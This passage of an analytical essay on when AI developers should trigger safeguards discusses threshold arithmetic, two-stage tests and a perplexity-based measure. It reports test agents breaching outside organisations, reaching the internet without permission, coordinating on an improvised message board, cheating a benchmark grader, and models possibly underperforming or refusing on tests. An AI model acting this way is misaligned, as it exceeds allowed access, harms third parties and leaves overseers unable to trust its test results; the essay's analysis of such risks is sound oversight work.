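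OpenAI also had protections that it did not use in these tests. It believes the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the incident, and that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

The alarm was probably late when judged against the Critical threshold. The models exploited previously unknown flaws at two organisations without anyone directing them. The targets may not have been "hardened" in OpenAI's sense, and the models pooled the work of many separate test runs, so the attack may be weak evidence of what one agent could do. Still, it came close to meeting OpenAI's complete-attack condition almost four weeks before the company announced that it could not rule out Critical for Astra.

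In late May, about six weeks before the breach, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security problem on July 5 did not know how significant these signs were, and a better capability threshold would not have fixed that.

The incident also exposed a circular problem with triggers based on tests. A developer learns how dangerous a model is by testing it with few safeguards, but needs to know how dangerous the model is to test it safely. The problem is worse for whole-task tests, because the model needs more tools, time and freedom than it does for a quiz. OpenAI now decides how carefully to run its tests by comparing the model with an older one, Sol. If the model is at least as capable as Sol, OpenAI requires monitoring whenever it trains the model by reinforcement learning or evaluates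 it with tools.

### When a developer cannot rule out danger

Taken literally, "cannot rule out" would apply to every model, since no test can prove that a danger is impossible. In practice a developer means that the evidence of safety is no longer good enough, given what a mistake would cost. It should apply safeguards when:

Probability of danger × cost of acting late > probability of safety × cost of needless safeguards

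Suppose acting late would cost $900 million in damage, and needless safeguards would cost $100 million in delays and lost customers. If the model has an 8% chance of being dangerous, the expected cost is $72 million for waiting and $92 million for acting, so the developer should wait. At 16%, the expected costs are $144 million and $84 million, so it should act. The two costs are equal at 10%.

A developer that acts when the probability of danger is exactly 10% will be wrong nine times out of ten, and outsiders may accuse it of raising needless alarms. But acting is still right if a missed danger would do so much more harm than a false alarm, so a run of early alarms is weak evidence that a trigger is badly set.

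The cut-off also depends on the safeguard's cost and effectiveness. If checking users' identities would deal with the danger for $20 million, the developer should do it once the probability of danger reaches about 2%. If the developer would have to halt development at a cost of $900 million, it should wait until the probability reaches 50%. These figures assume that the safeguards prevent all of the damage. If they prevented only half, the cut-off for the $100 million safeguards would rise from 10% to about 18%.

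Safeguards also take time to build. Suppose that the chance of the developer's newest model being dangerous doubles every month:

| Month | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the newest model is dangerous | 1% | 2% | 4% | 8% | 16% |

The developer needs the $100 million safeguards by month 4. If the safeguards take three months to build, work has to start in month 1, when the chance of danger is only 2%. Each extra month of building time halves the probability of danger at which work must begin. A developer that starts in month 4 must either stop for three months or continue without the safeguards, which is roughly the choice OpenAI faced in August.

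A whole-task test would probably show nothing in month 1, so the developer would have to start building safeguards based on evidence from component skills or shorter segments. It can abandon the safeguards if later results are reassuring, so it makes sense to set a low trigger for building them and a higher one for switching them on.

Developers have published little about the downsides of their safeguards. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. It has also warned users that Astra's safety checks will sometimes block legitimate work, including work on defence.

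### How triggers wear out

A test loses most of its value as a trigger once models score close to the maximum. After scores on OpenAI's hacking puzzles jumped from 27% to 76%, only 24 percentage points were left to distinguish all later models. A test that every new model passes may still justify a permanent filter, but it is useless for deciding when to pause.

Contamination, where a model has seen the answers during training, inflates scores and tends to cause early alarms. OpenAI rebuilt one of its exploit tests for Astra because of it. Cheating during the test can have the same effect. ExploitGym, the benchmark OpenAI was running in July, has 898 tasks, and no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them. Tasks from that group made up 93% of those that agents discussed on their message board. Most of the agents had already obtained the expected answers by cheating, and OpenAI's grader didn't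 check whether they had used the intended flaw. Their scores would have been worthless as a measure of their ability to exploit it, although a model that breaks into another company to find an answer has given its developer other evidence of danger.

A model that underperforms causes the opposite error. It may refuse a task, fail on purpose, or skip a part it treats as objectionable, as some models did in AISI's replication tests. Underperformance is particularly serious under the "cannot rule out" rule, because developers rule out a danger when models fail the tests for it.

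Suppose evaluators think there is a 30% chance that a model is dangerous. Harmless models always fail their test, and dangerous ones fail it 5% of the time. If the model fails, the chance that it is dangerous drops to about 2%. Now suppose there is also a 30% chance that a dangerous model would hold back on the test. The chance that the model is dangerous would then drop only to about 13%, which is above the 10% cut-off in the earlier example, so the developer would need to apply safeguards even though the model failed.

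In July, OpenAI's models reasoned explicitly about how the test would grade them in order to get a higher score. A model that can do this could presumably also work out how to get a lower one.

### Using one test to start another

A developer can use a component test and a whole-task test together. Suppose the component test misses 5% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 30% of safe ones, while the whole-task test misses 20% and wrongly flags 5%. If their errors are independent, the overall error rates depend heavily on how the developer combines the tests.

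| Rule for acting | Dangerous models missed | Safe models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Component test alone | 5% | 30% |
| Whole-task test alone | 20% | 5% |
| Either test | 1% | 33.5% |
| Both tests | 24% | 1.5% |

With a two-stage trigger, an alarm on the component test leads the developer to switch on the less disruptive safeguards, such as a filter, and start the whole-task test. The developer takes more disruptive measures, such as halting development, only if that test also raises an alarm. This avoids a choice between acting on either alarm, which is too disruptive if the response is a halt, and waiting for both, which is too risky if the response is only a filter. It also reduces testing. If one model in ten is dangerous, the developer has to run the whole-task test on only 36.5% of its models.

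The independence assumption is optimistic, since a model that holds back on one test may well hold back on the other. The developer also faces a risk between the two stages, because if the first set of safeguards is too weak, the whole-task test may itself cause the harm it was designed to predict.

OpenAI did something similar with Astra when it moved from a preliminary alarm to a formal rating, but its second stage was mainly harder component tests and did not end with a whole-task test.

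Other triggers don't depend on a test of dangerous capabilities. OpenAI wants developers to produce safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Because the run itself is the trigger, the requirement can't take effect too late, but developers would have to document harmless runs as well. Legal thresholds based on computing power have a similar advantage, because developers know before training begins roughly how much computing power they will use. OpenAI uses these thresholds in its framework for complying with the law but not in its own policy.

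### OpenAI's proposal for a shared measure

In November 2026 OpenAI suggested that developers also track a general measure of progress. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues for perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely continuations. Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. With natural logarithms, this means perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

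Eight days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A summary by ai-today.org, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), explains that developers would have to pass a series of thresholds, showing at each one that their safeguards were adequate before going further. They would use perplexity alongside other tests to decide when a model had reached a threshold. The first check would test how well people can monitor the model. OpenAI has not said where the first threshold should be or what evidence would be enough to pass it.

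Perplexity could be a good first-stage trigger because a developer can measure it before giving the model any tools or training it to act as an agent, which makes the measurement much safer than a cyber test. But perplexity alone doesn't show what a model will be able to do. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level. Developers would have to learn this by running component and whole-task tests on earlier models, then hope that the same relationship held for new ones.

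There is good reason to doubt that it would, because perplexity covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores although they came out almost three years apart. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a similar example in a reply on December 4. GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. Kaplan argued that if developers capped only pretraining, they would do more reinforcement learning instead, which "may be a more dangerous path".

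The July incident supports Kaplan's argument. OpenAI (2026) initially described its research model as "even more capable" than Sol, and later as comparable in scale. It also found that cheating and unauthorised communication between agents increased during a reinforcement learning run that contributed to the model. OpenAI hasn't published the model's perplexity, but a trigger based on pretraining could easily have put the model in the same category as Sol.

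The scores are also hard to compare between companies. Each company tests its models on its own private code, and companies may divide text into fragments differently, so a loss of 0.76 at OpenAI could be equivalent to a different loss at Anthropic. OpenAI concedes its test set is small. Ajeya Cotra of METR nevertheless called perplexity "a natural metric" for limits on the pace of development, and Mowshowitz thinks the trend within one company's models would be useful even without comparisons between companies. Someone would still have to check the figures, and the Rupture Brief reports that Kaplan suggested placing outside evaluators inside the companies, an idea missing from both of OpenAI's essays.

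A threshold that also bound competitors would reduce what a developer loses through needless safeguards, because part of that loss is the ground its rivals gain in the meantime. OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost". If a shared rule cut the cost of needless safeguards in the earlier example from $100 million to $50 million, the developer should act at a probability of about 5% instead of 10%. At the invented rate of one doubling a month, it would reach that point about a month earlier.
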